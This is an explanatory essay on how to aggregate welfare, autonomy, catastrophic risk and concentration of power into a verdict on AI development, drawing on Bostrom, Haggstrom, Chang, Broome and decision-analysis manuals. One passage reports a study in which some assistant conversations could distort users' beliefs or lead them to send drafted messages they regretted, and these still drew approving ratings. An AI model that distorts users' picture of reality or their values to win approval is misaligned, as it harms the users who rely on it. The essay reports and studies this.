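# Combining welfare, autonomy, catastrophic risk and concentration of power into one judgement of AI development

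## What an overall verdict on AI development has to combine

An overall verdict on AI development is a judgement that one course of development is acceptable, or better than another, all things considered. People make such judgements when they say that AI is going well or badly, that governments should slow it down, or that a company was right to release a new model. Better medicine, people's control over their own lives, the chance of a disaster that kills everyone and who ends up in charge have no common unit, so anyone who wants a single verdict needs a rule for combining them. Economists, decision analysts and philosophers have studied many such rules under the name of aggregation, and different rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts.

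### A dispute about what counts

Disagreement can begin even earlier, with the choice of what to put into the verdict. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when humanity should launch superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human) if all that counts is the length and quality of the lives of people who already exist. The simplest model in the paper compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody immediately, it still lengthens the average life as long as

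(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom's later models add safety research that improves with time, impatience and aversion to risk. They often favour a delay, usually of months or a few years, but many of them still accept a high risk of catastrophe.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's position abhorrent, though he disputes little of the factual picture. He agrees that one should weigh gains against risks, and that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds a superintelligence that shares human aims. But he objects that Bostrom's calculation omits future generations. It also measures people's well-being while mostly ignoring their preferences, and Haggstrom expects that most people would reject the gamble with some astonishment. Finally, it leaves out consent. He thinks a solid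 majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

A better estimate of the risk would not settle this, because the simple model favours launching whether the chance of annihilation is 10% or 60%. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that other important factors bear on which timeline would be best all things considered. Haggstrom anticipates the defence that the calculation is only partial and rejects it, arguing that researchers are answerable for which calculation they publish first.

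Bostrom and Haggstrom disagree about which values belong in the calculation, but in some other disputes about AI both sides appeal to the same value and disagree about how AI will affect it. For example, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Terence Tao (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accept that language models can now solve major open problems but regard the AI companies' push to do so as harmful. Replying in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed and that mathematicians can work together to interpret what the machines produce.

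### Four dimensions

A dimension is one respect in which someone judges a future. Four dimensions cover most of what people argue about when they discuss AI as a whole: human welfare, autonomy, catastrophic risk and concentration of power. They leave out other concerns, such as the welfare of animals and of AI systems.

*Welfare* is how well people's lives go, including their health and how long they live. Breast cancer screening is an unusually well-measured case. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each image. In the other group, AI decided whether an image needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and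 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were also somewhat rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

*Autonomy* is people's control over their own beliefs, values and actions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of approving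 ratings than average. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Even so, the finding is a reason to doubt that user satisfaction is a good measure of autonomy.

*Catastrophic risk* is the probability of extreme harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bostrom describes one route that does not require superintelligence, in which specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make new and more lethal biological weapons. A trial like the Swedish one, which supplies evidence about welfare, cannot measure this probability, because nobody can rerun the world many times and count the disasters.

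*Concentration of power* means that a few people, firms, states or AI systems control decisions, force or resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, devoted a chapter of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* to this danger. Haggstrom applies this worry to Amodei himself, whose position might allow him to start a runaway process of AI improvement without asking the rest of humanity. Attempts to make AI safer can also concentrate power. Bostrom notes that a pause on AI development with an exemption for national security might move the work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. He adds that enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus strong enough to make a totalitarian future more likely.

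### Ends, means and counting twice

The four dimensions do not all matter in the same way. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve a fundamental one. With an oil pipeline, following the safety procedures improves the construction, which prevents accidents and so saves lives. An analyst who scores a plan on all four would count the same benefit four times, so Keeney keeps means objectives out of the final evaluation. Likewise, in the mammography trial, finding more cancers is valuable mainly because the women may live longer or need gentler treatment.

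Hardly anyone doubts that welfare matters for itself. Autonomy plausibly matters both for its effects and for itself, since people who run their own lives tend to choose what suits them, and many would mind losing that control even if a wise machine chose better. Catastrophe is terrible chiefly because it ends lives and removes choices, although some people also care about the survival of humanity as such. Dispersed power is the hardest to classify this way. One common reason for wanting it is that unchecked rulers often end up harming those they rule. Another is the belief that it is wrong for a few people to hold everyone else at their mercy, however kindly they behave.

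*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, contains a test for whether two criteria count the same thing twice. A drug company compares two compounds that cost the same to develop and promise the same financial return, but one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that compound, it values meeting medical need for more than the money it brings in, and the two criteria deserve separate entries. Applying the test to AI means comparing two futures with exactly the same welfare, autonomy and risk, now and later, where power is widely spread in one and held by a few in the other. Someone who prefers the first values the spread of power for itself. Someone who is indifferent values it only for its effects, and so should either leave it out or keep those effects out of the other scores. People can answer differently without either being mistaken, because whether something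 is double counting depends on the values of whoever is deciding. Two dimensions that rise and fall together are not necessarily double counting either, since they may still measure separate goods.

Catastrophic risk needs extra care because it is a probability that people assign to a course of action beforehand, while welfare, autonomy and the distribution of power describe the world that results. A historian in 2100 could record whether a catastrophe had happened, but would find no "20% risk" among the century's events. There are two consistent ways to combine risk with the other quantities. The first is to build the probability into them, as Bostrom does. His expression for expected lifespan, (1 − *x*) × 1,400, already includes the possibility that everyone dies, so an analyst who used it as a welfare score and then deducted points for extinction risk would count the same deaths twice.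 The second is to score risk separately and score the rest on the assumption that no catastrophe occurs.

### Scales and dominance

How a score can be used depends on its scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, so a step from 40 to 50 is as large as one from 70 to 80, but the zero is arbitrary, as in Celsius temperature. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say "twice as much", as with years of life or probabilities.

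Analysts who score options from 0 to 100 normally intend an interval scale, on which a score of 80 is not five times as good as a score of 16. In the method that the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls direct rating, the worst option on a criterion gets 0 even if it has some benefit. An interval scale also does not show how a point on one dimension compares with a point on another. Comparing them requires a weight for each dimension, and changing the weights can change which option wins. *Multi-criteria analysis* advises officials against using 0-to-100 scores in tables if they will not go on to apply weights, because readers so easily assume that they can add the scores up.

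Comparing options by dominance avoids the problem. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This requires only a ranking of the options on each dimension, with no assumption about which dimensions matter more. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C. Dominance is therefore a natural place to begin, but it is rare in practice, and the procedure in the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* turns to trade-offs when no option dominates.

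### Three invented futures

The table compares three futures. In *Fast*, companies deploy AI as soon as they can build it, and medical and economic gains arrive early. In *Paced*, governments slow development to leave time for testing and adjustment, and the gains come later. In *Centralised*, a single state-backed project controls advanced AI, guards it closely and decides how to share the benefits. Higher scores are always better, so the table lists safety from catastrophe and dispersion of power instead of catastrophic risk and concentration of power.

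| Future | Welfare | Autonomy | Safety from catastrophe | Dispersion of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Paced | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Centralised | 70 | 40 | 90 | 10 |

These scores are invented, so they are not evidence of how a slower or more centralised path would turn out. A safety score of 40 means only that a future is less safe than one scoring 70, not that it has a 40% chance of survival. The scores for welfare, autonomy and dispersion describe each future if it escapes catastrophe, and the dispersion score covers only the value someone places on dispersed power for its own sake.

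No future in the table dominates another. Paced beats Fast on three dimensions, but Fast has far higher welfare. Fast beats Centralised on everything except safety. Paced beats Centralised on autonomy and dispersion but does worse on welfare and safety. This lack of dominance doesn't show that the futures are incomparable (neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good), because some further rule might still rank them.

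Leaving out a dimension can make one option dominate another, so a claim of dominance is only as reliable as the list of dimensions behind it. Paced dominates Fast if welfare is left out, and Fast dominates Centralised if safety is left out. Analysts often calculate cost separately, and the Government Analysis Function similarly warns that it would be premature to discard an option that looks dominated on its benefits, because it may be much cheaper.

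### Which question the verdict answers

People who ask for an overall verdict may want to know which of several futures is best, whether a particular course is acceptable, or what somebody should do next. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Someone might rank Paced above the other two futures and still find all three unacceptable, or find two acceptable without being able to say which is better.

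Part of the disagreement between Bostrom and Haggstrom comes from this difference. Bostrom uses his models to compare launch dates by their effects on existing people. Haggstrom holds that nobody may launch without consent, and a favourable life expectancy would not meet that demand, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the odds are good.

What to do next also depends on who is acting and what they can bring about. Bostrom stresses that nobody fully controls the timing of AI, that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or to less scrupulous developers, and that the calculations do not by themselves imply any policy. Sometimes it is sensible to learn more before choosing. In one of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker follows a policy of launching soon if safety tests go well and waiting if they keep failing, rather than fixing a launch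 date. Advice also does not always require a ranking of whole futures. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) lists considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy, and a government could use such a list to choose a general direction for policy while its members still disagreed about which long-term outcome to aim for.

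## When neither of two futures is better: incomparability, parity and vagueness

Welfare, autonomy, safety and dispersed power have no common unit, but it takes a further argument to show that nobody can rank futures that differ in all four. Values are incommensurable when no common unit measures them. Options are incomparable, in the usual sense, when neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that people easily infer incomparability from incommensurability, although one of two things can be plainly better even when they lack a common unit.

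### Values without a common unit

The word "incommensurable" goes back to Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, even though the diagonal is obviously longer. The analogy with values is loose, since both lengths have a place on the scale of real numbers, but some choices about AI can also be ranked without a common unit. Suppose that one course of development brings a cure for hay fever a week earlier than another, but lets a company's software decide where everyone lives and whom they marry. Most people would know at once which course was worse, though hardly anyone could say how many weeks of hay fever the choice of a spouse is worth.

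People who say that freedom has no price often mean that it is worth more than money. So they are ranking the two, because if freedom and money were incomparable, neither would be worth more. Chang calls such cases "emphatic comparability".

*Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) traces the modern use of "incommensurability" in ethics to Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin was a value pluralist, who thought that there are several fundamental values, such as justice and mercy or happiness and knowledge, and that people often have to sacrifice one to achieve another. A political ideology built around a single value will therefore sacrifice the rest. If Berlin was right, any course of AI development may lose something that matters, and someone can reasonably regret the loss of autonomy on a course they consider best. But they can regret that loss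 and still rank the options clearly. Pluralism alone does not make options incomparable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes. The opposite view, that there is only one fundamental value, does not guarantee a ranking either, because even pleasures might differ too much in quality to be ranked.

Whether two things are comparable also depends on the respect in which we compare them. The three invented futures are easy to rank for safety, with Centralised first and Fast last. The difficulty arises only when we try to rank them overall.

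### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that some options are incomparable starts from a small improvement to one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. These early versions, like Ronald de Sousa's in 1974, were about people's preferences. In 1986 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied the argument to value, using the example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career would not seem better than the musical one either.

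Now take someone who has studied Fast and Paced and judges that neither is better. Add a future called *Fast-plus*, which is the same as Fast except that its welfare score is 91 instead of 90. The argument then runs:

1. Fast is neither better nor worse than Paced.
2. Fast-plus is better than Fast.
3. Fast-plus is not better than Paced.
4. If Fast and Paced were equally good, anything better than Fast would also be better than Paced.

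The last three steps imply that Fast and Paced are not equally good, and the first step implies that neither is better.

Step 2 holds because Fast-plus dominates Fast, and step 4 follows from the meaning of "equally good". Steps 1 and 3 are judgements that do not follow from the scores. Someone who thinks 40 points of welfare obviously outweigh everything Fast loses will reject step 1, so the argument does not prove that Fast and Paced are incomparable. But it does give people who feel torn between them a way to tell whether the two are exactly tied, because one extra point would break an exact tie.

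### Why the extra point might not settle it

Philosophers disagree about what the result means, and the answer to "Is AI going well?" depends on who is right. Suppose a woman believes the world is on a course much like Fast, and takes the question to be whether that course is better than one like Paced.

**Ignorance.** Perhaps one of the futures is better, or they are exactly equal, and she cannot tell which. She would then not be justified in asserting steps 1 and 3, because there might be a difference she has failed to see. She should answer "I don't know", and she would have a reason to keep investigating. In real life, ignorance is always part of the explanation, because nobody knows how a slower course would have turned out.

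But ignorance may not explain everything. Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. The invented futures are similar because their scores leave no consequences to discover. If the woman still cannot rank them, missing facts about AI are not the reason. A defender of the ignorance view can reply that she doesn't know how much each value matters. This is difficult to refute, but the defender then has to explain how anyone could find out.

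**Incomparability.** Raz took the small-improvement pattern as the mark of incomparable options. On his view, "neither" is a complete answer, and anyone who insists that Fast is better or that it is worse is mistaken. He held that if there are good reasons for each of two incomparable options, reason still supports choosing either. Chang disagrees because she thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, such as one being better or the two being equal.

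**Parity.** Raz assumed that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two options can compare. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues for a fourth, which she calls being on a par. One of her examples is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been more creative than the other, and their creativity was too different to be equal, but the question still makes sense.

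Chang's main argument is the chaining argument. It imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart because he is worse. Chang then relies on the intuition that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, every sculptor back up the series is also comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Since neither Michelangelo nor Mozart is better and they are not equal, some other relation must hold between them.

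The invented futures can form a chain as well. If Fast's welfare score fell from 90 to 50, Paced would dominate it, so the two would be comparable. Forty one-point increases would then restore Fast's original score. If no one-point increase can make comparable futures incomparable, the original Fast is also comparable with Paced.

This resembles the sorites, an ancient fallacy that runs from the premise that adding one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap to the conclusion that no pile is ever a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument similarly exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang denies that the phrase is vague, but Elson finds her defence unsuccessful. The forty steps suggest a further difficulty. If a one-point change could never turn a future that is worse than Paced into one that is not worse, then Fast itself would be worse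 than Paced, which contradicts step 1. Chang therefore has to explain why small steps preserve comparability when they do not preserve being worse.

If parity exists, the woman can say not only that neither future is better, but also that Fast and Paced are similar enough in value that neither is vastly better. Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis of parity fits disagreements about AI particularly well. One option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if either preference is rationally permissible. The woman may then prefer Fast while her neighbour prefers Paced, without either making a mistake.

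Chang adds that someone facing options on a par can create a new reason to choose one of them by committing herself to it. The woman might commit herself to a life with more autonomy and so gain more reason to favour Paced. But such a commitment creates a reason for the person who makes it, and her neighbour may have made a different commitment.

**Vagueness.** John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, argues that "better" is merely vague. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and colours at the purple end definitely are not. Some colours in between are neither definitely redder nor definitely not redder, and making one of them slightly redder may not change that. On this view, Fast and Fast-plus are both borderline cases of being better than Paced, so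 steps 1 and 3 are neither definitely true nor definitely false.

Broome used to rely on what he calls the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The idea is that Y has the stronger claim to being better, and that this is enough to make it better.

Suppose some versions of Fast are definitely incomparable with Paced, but adding enough welfare makes Fast definitely better. Because "better" is vague, there should be borderline versions in between, which are definitely not worse than Paced but for which it is unsettled whether they are better. The collapsing principle implies that those versions are definitely better, so they are not borderline. A zone of definite incomparability therefore cannot have a vague boundary. Since "better" plainly does have vague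 boundaries, Broome concluded that no such zone exists.

Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle, in which a traveller prefers any large country to any country that isn't large and cares about nothing else. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome accepts the counterexample, though he considers the traveller's preference contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in common cases.

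His chapter puts more weight on other considerations. One is that comparisons seem to come in degrees. If "better" is vague, Fast-plus is closer than Fast to being better than Paced, because it is better than Paced under more of the ways of making the word precise. If both were definitely incomparable with Paced, it would be harder to see how the extra welfare could bring Fast-plus closer to being better.

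Broome also raises a puzzle about successive choices. Suppose a government chooses Paced over Fast-plus, and later, when Fast-plus is no longer available, switches from Paced to Fast. It ends up with Fast when it could have had Fast-plus. If Paced is incomparable with both, neither decision looks wrong. If "better" is vague, one of them was wrong, though there may be no fact about which, because on any precise meaning of the word, either Fast-plus is better than Paced or Paced is better than Fast.

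In her chapter of the collection, Chang denies that such a sequence must contain a mistake. Someone may turn down a banking career for interior design and later move into a banking job without the bonus. She regards this freedom to change direction, even at a loss, as part of what hard choices are for. Her defence is more convincing for an individual than for a society. The designer who returns to banking bears the loss herself, but the people who would have been healthier under Fast-plus may have had no say in the change.

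Her other objection is stronger. People can settle a vague question by stipulation, for instance by agreeing to count a man with thinning hair as bald. But if a parliament resolved to count Fast as "better" than Paced, everyone could still ask whether it really was. Someone who defends the vagueness account might answer that moral words are always open to dispute in this way. Chang replies that vagueness would then not help explain why the choice is hard.

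If Broome is right, the woman cannot truthfully answer with a definite yes or no. She can still say how close the case is to either answer, and each improvement in medicine or safety changes how close it is.

### Whether choosing reveals a trade-off

Someone who believes that all values reduce to one may object that this discussion is pointless, because people make such choices all the time and each choice reveals a trade-off. A government that allows Fast when it could have had Paced gains 40 points of welfare and gives up 20 of autonomy, 30 of safety and 10 of dispersion. On this view, the government has treated the gain as worth at least those losses, even if its ministers say that such values can't be traded off.

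The reply is a good answer to the claim that decisions are impossible when values have no common unit. People who deny making trade-offs may also be making them carelessly, and a consistent pattern of choices is evidence of what someone prefers.

However, choosing an option does not show that the person already preferred it. Economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume that, given any two options, people either prefer one or are indifferent between them. As Wang points out, this assumption excludes incomparability, so the method cannot provide evidence against incomparability. For example, an observer who sees only that a traveller booked Lisbon over Barcelona cannot tell whether she preferred Lisbon all along, found the two incomparable and picked one, or started with no preference and formed one by thinking it over.

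Even a choice that does express a preference reveals little about the rate of exchange. If points of autonomy, safety and dispersion counted equally, preferring Fast to Paced would show only that each was worth less than two-thirds of a point of welfare, and possibly nothing. If the same government preferred Paced to Fast-plus on another occasion, no fixed rate would fit both choices.

The overall course of AI is even weaker evidence of how anyone weighs welfare against autonomy. Companies, investors, voters and users each make decisions about their own small part, and nobody has chosen the resulting future over another.

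### From machines that choose to people who judge

Several philosophers have recently applied these ideas to AI design. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang complains that current design "makes no room for hard choices". Some systems can represent uncertainty, incomplete rankings or vagueness, but she considers hard choices distinct from these. A program that scores every option on one scale can rank one option above another or treat them as tied, but it cannot represent them as on a par. Chang concludes that machines that share human values and choose on people's behalf should face hard choices too, and should then stop and wait for a human to decide.

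Wang thinks Chang says too little about which systems she has in mind, and looks more closely at how engineers handle several objectives at once. One common method is a weighted sum. The planning software of a self-driving car, for example, combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one score and selects the path with the best score. Two options can tie, but the smallest improvement to either one breaks the tie, so a system of this kind can never reproduce the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

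The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, discards the dominated options and keeps the rest. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. It compared deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances, identified the undominated policies, and left the choice to policymakers. This avoids a false total, but it cannot identify incomparability either. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both remain, since the cake offers a pleasure that the other option doesn't, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Two equally good options would also remain.

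Wang concludes that a system designed purely to optimise cannot recognise incomparable options. One possible remedy is to run several defensible sets of weights and treat a choice as hard when their results differ. The argument fits large language models less well, because they can readily describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang thinks that when they do this, the models are imitating a decision-maker without weighing any objectives of their own. That claim is disputable, and it does not follow from the mathematics of optimisation.

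In *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri (2026) draws a broader conclusion from Berlin, arguing that no fixed set of values will keep advanced AI reliably aligned with what people care about, partly because values are plural. Spizzirri reads Berlin as saying that fundamental values have no common measure. A utility function assigns a number to every state of the world and so ranks them all. Spizzirri infers that no such function could represent human values completely.

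The inference fails because, as the hay fever case shows, options can be ordered without a common unit. Economists often treat utility as a merely ordinal scale. To rule out a complete utility function, Spizzirri would need to show that some pair of options is truly incomparable or on a par, which requires something like the small-improvement argument as an extra premise. If Broome is right, even that would not establish definite gaps in the ordering, although there might still be no single correct function.

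Spizzirri also considers systems that keep a list of undominated options. He argues that when such a system acts, it has to weight the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a human, and that choosing arbitrarily gives up the claim to be aligned with human values. But if neither of two options is better, picking one arbitrarily need not betray any value. Wang would happily toss a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, though not in a case like that of Sartre's student.

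These arguments apply only partly to people who judge AI as a whole. A machine driving a car has to do something at every moment, while a person asked for a verdict can decline to rank Fast and Paced and explain why. A legislature is more like the machine, since leaving the law unchanged also has effects, but it can act without claiming that its choice is better. How to act on an incomplete ranking is a separate problem.

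Wang's point about optimisation does apply to the methods people use. A committee that adds up weighted scores for whole futures will always get a ranking or a tie, even when its members would say, if asked directly, that neither future was better.

Chang's remedy is the hardest to apply to humanity's choice about AI. A machine can stop and refer a hard choice to a human, but humanity has nobody else to ask. Individuals can commit to a career or a marriage, whereas a commitment to one future for AI would bind billions of people, many of whom would have chosen differently. Someone would need the authority to make that commitment, which is close to Haggstrom's complaint that a favourable calculation cannot replace consent.

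## Weighted scoring: how multi-criteria decision analysis produces a total

In 1772 the chemist Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice on a difficult decision. Franklin told him to write the reasons for and against in two columns and strike out any that balanced each other, such as one reason for and two weaker ones against. The reasons left would show him what to do. Franklin called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra".

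Weighted scoring, usually called multi-criteria decision analysis, does the same job with numbers. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the first complete account of it in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, and governments now use versions of it to choose roads, suppliers and sites for nuclear waste.

### From scores to a total

The analyst lists the options and the dimensions, then records how each option performs on each dimension. A value function turns each performance into a score, because the same improvement can matter more at one level than at another. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, raising the capacity of an emergency service from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds about 10. To draw the value function, the analyst asks people which performance lies halfway in value between the worst and the best, then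 repeats the question for each half.

Each dimension also gets a weight, and the weights sum to 1. If *v* stands for an option's score on a dimension and *w* for that dimension's weight, the option's total is

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

With equal weights of 0.25, Fast gets 0.25 × (90 + 50 + 40 + 60) = 60. The table shows the totals for this and two other sets of weights.

| Weights | Fast | Paced | Centralised |
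|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on every dimension | 60 | **65** | 52.5 |
| 0.7 on welfare, 0.1 on each of the others | **78** | 56 | 63 |
| 0.7 on safety, 0.1 on each of the others | 48 | 68 | **75** |

Each future wins once, although the scores stay the same. A sensitivity test measures how far the weights must move before the winner changes. If the other three dimensions always share the remaining weight equally, Fast overtakes Paced once welfare's weight rises above one-third, and Centralised overtakes Paced once safety's weight rises above about 0.54. Starting from equal weights, Paced therefore still wins if people care considerably more about safety, but can lose if they care only a little more about welfare.

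*Multi-criteria analysis* reports that totals often depend remarkably little on the exact weights. One reason is that options that do well on one dimension tend to do well on others, so moving weight between those dimensions changes little. The invented futures lack this pattern, and real disputes about AI may lack it too, since people disagree most about courses of action that are good in one respect and bad in another. A later section discusses what to conclude when people cannot agree on the weights.

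The manual treats a total as an aid to thinking. In its running example, the Jones family scores seven toasters, and a long-slot Tefal wins with 70 points. In the shop, they see that it is too long for their small kitchen and buy the runner-up, which scored 61. They had left size out of their criteria. Someone who dislikes the highest-scoring future should likewise check whether a criterion is missing before deciding that their dislike is a mistake.

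### What adding the scores assumes

Adding scores is a compensatory rule, meaning a large enough gain on one dimension can make up for any loss on another. It also requires mutual preferential independence, which means the rate at which someone would trade one dimension for another must not depend on the level of any third.

The condition concerns preferences, so dimensions can be correlated and still satisfy it. Cars with plush interiors usually cost more, but a buyer can still prefer both a plusher interior and a lower price. Preferences between wines can fail the condition, because many people can't say which bottle they prefer until they have chosen their food. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to look out for people who answer "it depends" when asked for a preference.

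Catastrophic risk violates the condition, because the scores for welfare, autonomy and dispersion of power are meaningless if everyone dies. How much welfare someone should give up for a better chance of survival therefore depends on how much autonomy people would have, and how dispersed power would be, if they survived.

Suppose a policy would raise welfare from 50 to 60 but lower the chance of escaping catastrophe from 90% to 80%. Suppose also that a surviving world is worth the plain average of its scores for welfare, autonomy and dispersion of power, and that catastrophe is worth zero. If autonomy and dispersion are both 80, the policy lowers the expected value from 0.9 × 70 = 63 to 0.8 × 73.3 = 58.7. If both are 10, it raises the expected value slightly, from 21 to 21.3. A weighted sum can't give both results, because the weight it puts on welfare and survival doesn't depend on the autonomy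 and dispersion scores.

Keeney and Raiffa allowed for such cases with formulas that include products. Let *s* be safety and *q* the quality of the future if it survives, both on scales from 0 to 1. A more general formula is

*V* = *a s* + *b q* + (1 − *a* − *b*) *s q*

Here *a* is the value of certain survival in a world of the worst quality, and *b* is the value of the best quality with no chance of survival. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the product term disappears, leaving an ordinary weighted sum. But *b* should be zero, since a good future has no value if nobody survives to live in it. If the worst surviving world is also no better than catastrophe, *a* is zero too, and the formula reduces to *V* = *s q*. People who value humanity's survival for its own sake can instead keep *a* above zero.

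Using the product for the three futures requires actual probabilities of survival, which the safety scores do not provide. The averages of the other three scores are 66.7 for Fast, 63.3 for Paced and 40 for Centralised. Fast beats Paced unless slowing down raises the chance of survival by more than about 5% in relative terms, for instance from 90% to more than 94.7%. Even if Centralised removed the risk completely, it would beat Fast only if the chance of survival under Fast were below 60%.

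Someone could make Centralised win the weighted sum by giving safety a weight of 0.7, but to make it win under the product they would have to make a claim about how dangerous Fast is, which evidence can support or weaken. People use the same product in arguments about the long-term future when they multiply the chance of survival by how well things go afterwards.

There are two reasons not to abandon addition. If the options differ only slightly in risk, say between 1% and 2%, the product behaves almost like a weighted sum. Products also take more work to set up. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes an early study of a blood bank in which Keeney found that two dimensions, running short of a patient's blood type and letting blood go out of date, were not independent. Although the formula had only those two dimensions, building such a model is beyond most non-specialists, according to the manual.

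The product also doesn't account for people's attitudes to risk, since a 50% chance of a future worth 80 scores the same as a certain future worth 40. To represent a preference for the certain future, analysts need a utility function, which they derive from choices between gambles. The Government Analysis Function recommends this method for decisions with very serious consequences.

### Averages that punish one very low score

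Another objection to simple addition is that it lets good scores on some criteria make up for a terrible score on another. One response is to use a geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root.

| | Fast | Paced | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 65 | 52.5 |
| Geometric mean | 57.3 | 64.4 | 39.8 |

Paced's total hardly changes because its scores are close together. Centralised loses almost 13 points because it scores only 10 for dispersion, and if that score fell to zero, its total would be zero however safe and prosperous it was. The choice of zero is therefore crucial. If zero marks only the worst option available, a future would get a total of zero merely for coming last on one criterion. The section on social choice covers which scales permit which formulas.

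The Human Development Index ranks countries by life expectancy, schooling and income per person, each converted to a score between 0 and 1. Until 2009 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. In 2010 the UN Development Programme switched to the geometric mean, so that a country could no longer fully offset a poor result on one component with a good result on another.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. He calculated how much extra annual income per person would raise a country's index by as much as one more year of life expectancy. In the richest countries the amount was almost $9,000, but in Zimbabwe it was about 50 cents.

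The Zimbabwean figure follows from the formula. Zimbabwe's recorded income was $176 per person, barely above the $163 that the index counted as zero, so its income score was close to zero. When one score is that low, a tiny improvement in it raises the product by a large proportion and can offset a large loss in another component. A reader who used the index to guide policy would conclude that a year of life was worth far less in a poor country than in a rich one. Instead of returning to simple addition, Ravallion proposed another index that would still limit how far one component could offset another.

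Choosing between futures means accepting some trade-offs and refusing others, so a person who uses a geometric mean to choose can't disregard the trade-offs it implies. A defender of the index could do so, on the grounds that it is for comparing countries and was never meant to guide spending. In Centralised, raising dispersion from 10 to 11 would make up for a fall in safety from 90 to 82. People who adopt the geometric mean because they fear concentrated power may not have meant to accept that trade-off.

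### Why a weight needs a range

The weights so far have been placeholders. A weight of 0.25 for welfare sets how much 100 points of welfare count towards the total, but nobody has defined scores of 0 and 100.

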